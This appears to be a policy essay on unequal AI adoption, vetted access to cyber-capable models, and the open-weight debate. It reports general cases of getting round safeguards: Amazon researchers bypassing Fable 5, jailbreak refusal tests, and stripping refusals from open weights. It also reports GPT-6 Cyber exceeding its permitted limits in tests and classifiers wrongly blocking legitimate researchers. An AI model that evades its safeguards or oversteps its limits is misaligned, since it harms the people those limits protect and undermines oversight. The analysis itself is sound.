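|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and in percentage points it is. But people in the North are about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South, and this ratio has hardly changed. In the latest quarter, use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South than in the North.

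We can learn little from these figures about the quality or amount of AI that people use. According to Forsal.pl, one visit to any of 19 tools makes someone a user, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day. The estimates may also be inaccurate for countries where few people use Microsoft's products. Microsoft put China at 16.4% in early 2026, while official Chinese statistics had put it much higher. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft does not yet count every new service and plans to include more, which should raise China's figure in particular. China has so many people that a large correction could noticeably change the average for the South.

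Wealth and closeness to the developers do not fully explain which countries use AI most. In the second quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates led the world in generative AI use at 73.3%, while the United States, home to most of the leading companies, reached 33%, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*. The newspaper credits the Emirates' lead to government investment and digital infrastructure, but Microsoft's usage figures alone are not enough to confirm the cause.

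Language also affects AI adoption. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. In early 2026, South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains in adoption, which Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* partly attributes to better performance in Asian languages. Developers can reduce this kind of inequality by training models on more languages. IT-Online reports that many African languages remain under-represented in the data used to build current systems, and that Microsoft is working with the Masakhane African Languages Hub to create more data in them.

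### How unequal is heavier use?

Anthropic's index covers only Claude, but it measures how much people use it as well as whether they have tried it. Anthropic divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use is proportional to population. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* gives scores from the June 2026 data of 6.40 for Australia, 0.96 for Brazil and 0.14 for Haiti. Per person of working age, Australia uses Claude about 46 times as much as Haiti. Australia and Haiti are near the extremes, so their scores are not directly comparable with Microsoft's averages for whole regions. Claude is also especially popular with programmers, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be for a general chatbot.

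A country's total use of AI can give a misleading picture of access. India is the second-largest market for Claude, but The Indian Express reports that it ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for more than half of India's use, and 45% of the tasks are related to software. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Fan and Nguyen (2026) find a similar pattern across developing economies, where a small group of professionals generates almost all of the value, measured by the labour cost AI saves in each occupation. Their estimates come from Anthropic's data, so they may miss people who use other companies' free chatbots.

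Anthropic has argued that income explains most of the difference between countries in how much people use Claude. By its estimate, use per person is 0.7% higher where income per person is 1% higher, so a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much per person. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed the company's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Other factors, such as language, schooling or government policy, may therefore explain some of the difference, and poorer countries have some reason to think they could use AI more without first becoming rich.

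### Would cheaper AI close the gaps?

The companies' usual answer to unequal access is that prices are falling. Altman expects lower prices to lead to "much more use". Adoption is rising almost everywhere, and in the South it rose from 14.1% to 16.2% in well under a year. Cheap models also make free tiers possible, so the gaps might be larger if costs had not fallen.

But if Altman's rate held, the price of a given level of AI fell about fourfold between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, yet the ratio between North and South stayed almost the same. A likely reason is that price was not what kept most non-users away. Free chatbots have existed since 2022, yet fewer than one in five people of working age used any AI tool in the latest quarter. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basic electricity, connectivity and computing needed for AI. The World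 Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak management and weak institutions as obstacles.

The figures in Anthropic's March report also point to causes of unequal use other than the price of AI. Within the United States, the top five states' share of use per person fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. Among countries, the top 20's share rose from 45% to 48%. AI became cheaper for both groups, but American states already have similar infrastructure, schools and language. Even among the states, the gap is closing more slowly than before, and Anthropic now expects them to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

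Late starters may have another disadvantage. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was still about 4 points after the company controlled for differences in task, model and country. If people improve with practice, those who start early will keep some of their advantage even after everyone has the same model. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Claude itself judged which conversations were successful, and people who got poor results may have given up before reaching six months.

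Cheaper AI may also affect workers differently in rich and poor countries. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June report. Respondents outside high-income countries estimated that AI could already do about 10 percentage points more of their work than respondents in high-income countries did, and people in lower-income countries were more worried about job losses. The sample is far from representative, since only 12% were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics. But the answers raise the possibility that AI will replace more of people's work in poorer countries, in which case equal access would not bring equal benefits.

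The World Bank advises developing economies to concentrate on affordable "small AI" for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs, instead of building frontier models. This approach gives up on equal model quality in the hope of improving people's ability to benefit. That is probably a good trade for a clinic that needs reliable help in its patients' own language, but it would do less for a software company whose foreign rivals use the strongest models.

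## How do companies decide who may use dangerous capabilities?

Companies deliberately limit who can use a few AI capabilities, whereas the limits caused by price, language and poor infrastructure are mostly unintended. Under restricted access, a company gives a capability only to users it has approved, usually after checking who they are and what they want it for. Most of these capabilities concern cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. For example, someone who can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help repair it or use it to break in.

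### From testing a model to approving a user

Companies start by testing what a new model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, which put it at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's safety policy. The company then trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

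Because trained refusals sometimes fail, companies add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". For example, a programmer's request to find security flaws in some code looks the same whether the programmer maintains the code or wants to attack the people who use it. A wider margin stops more attackers but turns away more honest users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's less capable Opus 4.8 handles it instead.

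The last step is to give approved users more access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's general models without the usual cybersecurity filters, while Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically to do security work and refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI tested both on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters and 2.0% through Blue, while the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters makes almost no difference for the most dangerous work because the general model itself still refuses. Blue is more useful for ordinary defence, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix works.

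### From chosen partners to an application form

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to start early because it reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful with them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, because Anthropic promoted fears about a model that hardly anyone could examine. The publicity was similar, but there was more to check this time because Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the system's maintainers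 had already repaired it.

In June, Anthropic began to sell one underlying model under two names. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with fewer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also share an underlying model. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for access through a programme with published criteria, and Glasswing's members are moving into the programme's highest tier.

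OpenAI began with a broader group. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April OpenAI was extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. As its models improved, it gave the strongest functions to fewer people. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, and that OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, all approved Red customers were to get it over the following weeks. Google also initially restricted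 access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

The table compares the two programmes for which the companies have published the most detail.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations for Defense Access; organisations only for Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Individuals and organisations doing authorised security work |
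| What approval unlocks | Defense: analysing attacks and confirming flaws. Red Team: authorised break-in tests. Specialized: such tests on critical systems, for example power grids | Blue: general models without the usual filters. Red: models trained for finding and exploiting flaws |
| Checks | Photo ID or business registration, plus proof of relevant work for the higher tiers | Identity checks, secure accounts and legal statements about use |
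| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps data on use by default and has people review automated warnings | OpenAI monitors use; for GPT-6 Cyber it also checks behaviour against what the user may do |
| After a rejection | Apply again after seven days | The August announcement gives no procedure |
| Who decides | Anthropic, working with the US government on Specialized Access | OpenAI |

The higher tiers have much stricter requirements. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher with a paid account can get Defense Access with a passport and a description of the work, and the company aims to answer within two days. A firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as professional accreditation, and can have at most 75 approved users. Specialized Access allows at most 25, and Anthropic sets no target time for a decision. No tier permits extortion, election interference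 or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and its page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

A company that checks a person's identity still can't know what they will do later, or whether someone will steal their account. The Verge Today reports that at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions. Both companies therefore monitor approved users and impose security rules. OpenAI, for example, requires individual members to use physical security keys. But monitoring creates another risk, because records of a firm's security work may describe unrepaired flaws. Anthropic is developing a system that lets customers keep these records on infrastructure they control while still running automated checks on the records.

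Vetting users also doesn't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. International Business Times Australia reports that in OpenAI's tests, which left out the safety instructions used in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted limits in 0.07% of runs, or about one in 1,400, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls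 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The government therefore issued a directive restricting the models, and Anthropic decided that it could comply only by suspending them completely. Accounts differ on who issued the directive. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes it to the Department of Commerce, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) attributes it to the White House.

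The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Amazon and the government could check it because they had the report and could run the other models themselves.

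Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. If Anthropic was right about the technique, honest users got a worse product and very little protection.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to have it back, but partners abroad had to wait longer. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote on 18 June to demand the legal justification for the order.

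Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has begun to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions: how much more the jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question. A common scale would make government action easier to predict, though officials would still have to choose the score at which they cut off millions of users.

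### Does a head start help defenders?

The case for giving defenders early access depends on how quickly software makers can release fixes, called patches. If defenders find flaws and software makers patch them first, attackers who later get an equally strong model will have fewer to exploit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes Anthropic's prediction in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so the head start may be short.

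Defenders have clearly found many flaws. By 2 June, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Early on, Anthropic itself found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

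It is harder to establish how many flaws have been fixed. CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests patches, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But the product was then running on Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. The figure is therefore evidence that a widely available model helps defenders, but it is weak evidence about the benefit of reserving Mythos for a few of them. The fixes were also in different software from the 10,000 flaws, so the two numbers don't give the share of flaws that defenders have fixed.

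Reports conflict on whether the flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber have been fixed. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers along with proposed patches, and that independent verification is limited. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites CyberScoop as saying that the owners had patched all the flaws, but also cites TechCrunch's more modest claim that the Linux project had prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". A proposed patch protects nobody until a maintainer has checked and released it and users have installed it. Publishing a patch can also help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated.

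Anthropic says the main difficulty is now verifying flaws, telling the right people and writing patches, rather than finding the flaws. Much of this work falls to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) drew a similar conclusion and introduced tools meant to speed up repairs as well as discovery. Anthropic has also promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and given $4 million to open-source security organisations, while OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources. Even so, a joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

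TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA, put the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each potential issue. That is cheap for defenders, but an attacker with an equally capable model could search at a similar price and might need only one unpatched flaw.

On this evidence, strong models help defenders find serious flaws quickly, and at least some of the repairs would probably have taken years without the models. The evidence doesn't show how many attacks the restrictions prevented. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare software that Glasswing's members scanned with similar software they didn't scan, measuring how long serious flaws remained open and how often attackers used them.

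### Why biology is different

The argument for a head start is much weaker in biology, where defences reach people far more slowly than patches reach computers. Early access can still help people prepare vaccines or detection systems, but they would need a much longer head start to get the same benefit. Anthropic therefore also restricts some of its models' biological capabilities, and vetted researchers can apply for greater access through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity or biology work does not give access to the other field's restricted capabilities.

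Whether public access to AI makes biological attacks more likely depends partly on how much AI helps people who lack laboratory skills. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The groups were roughly equal in size, so that is about four people against five, and we can conclude almost nothing from the difference. In an analysis made after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

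The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But those models were much weaker than Mythos 5.2 or Astra. A trained biologist might also gain more from a model than a beginner would, because they could recognise its mistakes and already know how to handle cells. So the result does not support lifting the restrictions on current models, nor is it enough by itself to justify them.

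The restrictions seem to hinder most scientists little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports a score of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. But the average scores could be this close even if a small group were badly affected, for example if the safeguards blocked half of a virologist's questions.

### Who chooses, and who has to wait?

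Many critics object to private companies deciding who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that access to models now gives security firms a competitive advantage. The companies also make money from the arrangement. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical revenue stream. This gives companies a reason to approve large customers quickly and to describe their models as dangerous enough to be worth paying for.

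Somebody has to choose, though, unless everyone gets the capability or nobody does. Anthropic's published criteria are better than choosing partners privately, because rejected applicants can at least see which criteria they don't meet. Government control would not automatically be fairer, as shown in June when the foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent outside body might eventually be the best home for such projects. That body could also hear appeals, which would reduce the conflict of interest.

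Others complain that large firms and the US government's friends come first. Glasswing began with some of the richest companies in the world, and Anthropic reviews the highest tier together with US officials. Anthropic replies that its partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target. This is a good answer for shared software, since a patch to Linux or Chrome also protects people in countries without access to Mythos, but not for a regional hospital or water company that runs old, specialised software nobody in Glasswing makes.

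Anthropic and OpenAI both try to reach small organisations through security products they already use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into tools that protect hospitals and utilities, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announces a similar scheme. These schemes let more organisations benefit from the models without giving them direct control. But a small organisation then depends on both the developer and the security vendor, and may have no staff to install the patches they recommend.

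Safeguards also block legitimate researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models, and Hugging Face's staff had the same problem while investigating the intrusion into their network. The companies reply that verification is quick and the filters are improving. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude one morning and getting approval that afternoon. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer mistaken blocks in cybersecurity than before, partly because the public model is now allowed to find flaws, but not to develop attacks that use them.

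One quick approval is weak evidence of the average wait, and Anthropic acknowledges that reviews for Red Team Access take longer than its two-week target. Even two days is too long for someone whose network is under attack, so verification works best for people who apply before they need access. Verification also excludes researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the checks to those that banks must make on their customers. The comparison is useful, but US law made banks liable for ignoring what malicious customers did with their money, while AI developers have largely written their own rules on whom to trust.

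Some security researchers argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers, according to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA. Defenders who follow the rules wait for approval, while attackers can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The size of this disadvantage depends on how far the downloadable models lag behind the restricted ones.

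## Should anyone be able to download the strongest models?

Restricting a closed model does little to stop an attacker who can download an equally capable one. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or supervises, and customers send it requests. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and retrain the model without permission. The developer can no longer see or block what people do with their copies, or take the model back. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in June 2026 because it controlled access, but Z.ai, a Chinese developer, could not do the same with GLM-5.3 after publishing it in August.

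Some of these models come with conditions, though many people call them "open source". Mistral, a French developer, lets people retrain Mistral Large 4 and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence to offer it to others as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

### What people gain

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes several benefits of open weights. They give users independence, since a provider can't change or retire a model that someone has already downloaded. They also help with privacy, since a hospital, for example, can analyse patient records on its own computers without sending them to a foreign company. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including some by the institute.

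Open models also put pressure on prices. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long cybersecurity tests cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but V4-Pro did not get as far.

Downloadable models appeal to poorer countries because a university or local company can adapt them to languages that American developers neglect. But the hardware is expensive. Mistral's examples all use eight graphics processors, and a local company that bought them to serve others would still need Mistral's commercial licence. Smaller models are more promising. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Poorer countries could therefore get much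 of the benefit from models well below the frontier, which are usually also the safest to release.

### What the developer gives up

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that release is irreversible, so a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can do little about it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but AISI points out that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its normal abilities.

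Refusal rates therefore measure how the original model behaves, not what an altered copy would do. Mistral, for example, reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests. Some models barely need altering before they can be misused. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, the model's safeguards did not block offensive cybersecurity work.

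Most people don't own the hardware to run a very large model, so they rent access from a hosting company. The host can screen requests and ban customers, which preserves some control in practice. This may stop a careless attacker, but not one who can obtain private hardware.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders too. His staff used the open model GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, and he says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's example also doesn't show that defenders need open weights, because approved access to a closed model, which Hugging Face later received, could have met the same need.

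The danger of a release also depends on what people can already download. If several open models can write a certain kind of attack, another one adds little risk. The first open model to gain a dangerous capability adds much more, so the case for caution applies mainly to the few developers of the most capable open models.

### Meta's changes of position

Meta was for years the best-known American supporter of open models. It launched its Llama family in 2023, and in a July 2024 letter Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward" for AI. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also argued that giving models away would not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not make its money by selling access to them.

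A year later, in the letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Fortune (2025) described this as a caveat to his promise to share the benefits broadly. Meta's strategy had also changed, which Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes to the poor reception of Llama 4, released in April 2025. The company formed a new research team and began to favour proprietary models that it could charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. It released the first, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. Meta was now selling access to its best model, so the commercial reason Zuckerberg had given in 2024 no longer applied.

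In August 2026 Meta partly returned to releasing model weights, publishing those of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, together with an essay by Zuckerberg on distributing AI. He asked the US government to reduce barriers to open American models, especially restrictions on training data, and opposed restricting foreign open models. He also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Axios reported that Meta had promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in coming weeks", and Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

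Meta gave that model extra safety training because people could modify it, and said the model met its release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Meta's next model, known internally as Watermelon, will better test its position. Zuckerberg expects it to be more powerful than Muse Spark, but Mint's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg calls for fewer US AI curbs* reported in August that it was unclear whether Meta would release the weights.

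Some critics think none of this addresses the main danger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked in Fortune (2026) what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter". He wants governments to pause advanced AI development, whether or not companies publish the weights.

### What other developers release

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would release its first open language model in six years, as PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* reported. It released two that August, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scores 150.0, and an open model Alibaba had published in July scores 145.8. The estimates are uncertain,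 but OpenAI appears to have released a useful model without releasing its strongest one or surpassing the best open models already available.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers also retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model in those fields. This test is much more informative than a refusal rate because it estimates what someone could do after removing the safeguards.

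| Open-weight model | Weights published | Hardware | Developer's main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | One data-centre graphics processor | Tested a deliberately dangerous version |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | At least 217 GB | Held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Two high-end Mac Studio computers | Extra safety training |
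| Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | Eight graphics processors in Mistral's examples | Adapted its safeguards; gave a specialised security version only to selected partners |

Mistral offered a preview on 6 October, promised the weights by the end of the month, and released them two days early. It acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. It also says the model has the highest score of any Western open model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, but Chinese open models score higher.

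Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI says this is the first case he knows of in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, as Anthropic does. But verification can't restrict access to abilities that are already in the published weights.

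Governments have mostly left these decisions to developers. The US government told companies in August that its voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, Business Standard reports. The European Union exempts freely licensed models from some duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes if they were trained with a very large amount of computing power.

### How far behind are open models?

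Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It then averaged the number of days between the two dates. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between the scores of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored 153.5.

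This method favors open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times with resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If an open model counts as caught up only when its main score is higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch also says the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and closed developers don't always release their strongest models.

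AISI measured cybersecurity separately and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. It gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones requiring an expert with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders.

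Both lags were shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025, but AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, by then the top open model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so this does not establish that the gap has widened again.

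### What can defenders do with a few months?

These estimates suggest that when a company restricts a new cybersecurity capability, attackers may be able to download something similar within about half a year. For example, anyone could download GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the first Glasswing partners. On a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 wrote complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. These results come from Anthropic, which benefits when people worry about open competitors. But GLM-5.3 is also strong by Z.ai's figures, though still well behind the newer Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks.

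Five months may be enough to fix a browser that updates automatically, but not a water company's old equipment, and biological defences usually take even longer. So a five-month lag can justify a temporary restriction in one field and be nearly useless in another.

Each stronger closed model gives defenders a new head start. They can stay ahead for as long as downloadable models lag behind closed ones, provided they repair flaws as quickly as they find them. But a published fix can help attackers exploit the flaw before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but not yet in the version people were using. Each attack cost about $1,000. Defenders therefore have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, no matter how long they had to find the flaw.

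The lag also limits how long restrictions on closed models make sense. Companies should review their filters whenever a strong open model appears, and keep those that still block something people can't easily get elsewhere.

### Could some capabilities stay out of reach?

Supporters of restrictions can reply that averages hide the hardest capabilities, which open developers may take much longer to reproduce. Some evidence supports this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin on offensive tasks, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because distillation can copy only what another model outputs, and closed models usually refuse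 to write attacks.

High training costs are a less reliable barrier. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 about six months after Grok 4's release, using about 1% as much computing power for training. The estimate of Grok 4's computing power is speculative, and benchmark scores may overstate the open model's abilities. Even if the true figure were 10%, the second company to reach a capability would spend far less on training than the first.

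A different approach is to build safeguards that survive changes to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data so that their models never learned it. The models resisted extensive retraining on the subject and showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities. But they were small and could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. AISI concludes that no current method guarantees safety, although combining several could reduce the risk.

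Filtering is also harder to apply to cybersecurity. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a good general assistant, but finding and exploiting flaws takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing software. A developer who wants to release a first-rate programming model may be unable to leave out the hacking skills, and would then have to decide whether and when to publish the weights.

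## Would wide access spread power?

People who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer later decides, but most people use AI through a company that can change or end the service. OpenAI still expects wide access to spread power, and Altman contrasts a future in which people hold power with one in which a few companies do. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already included decentralised power among the expected results of "democratized access".

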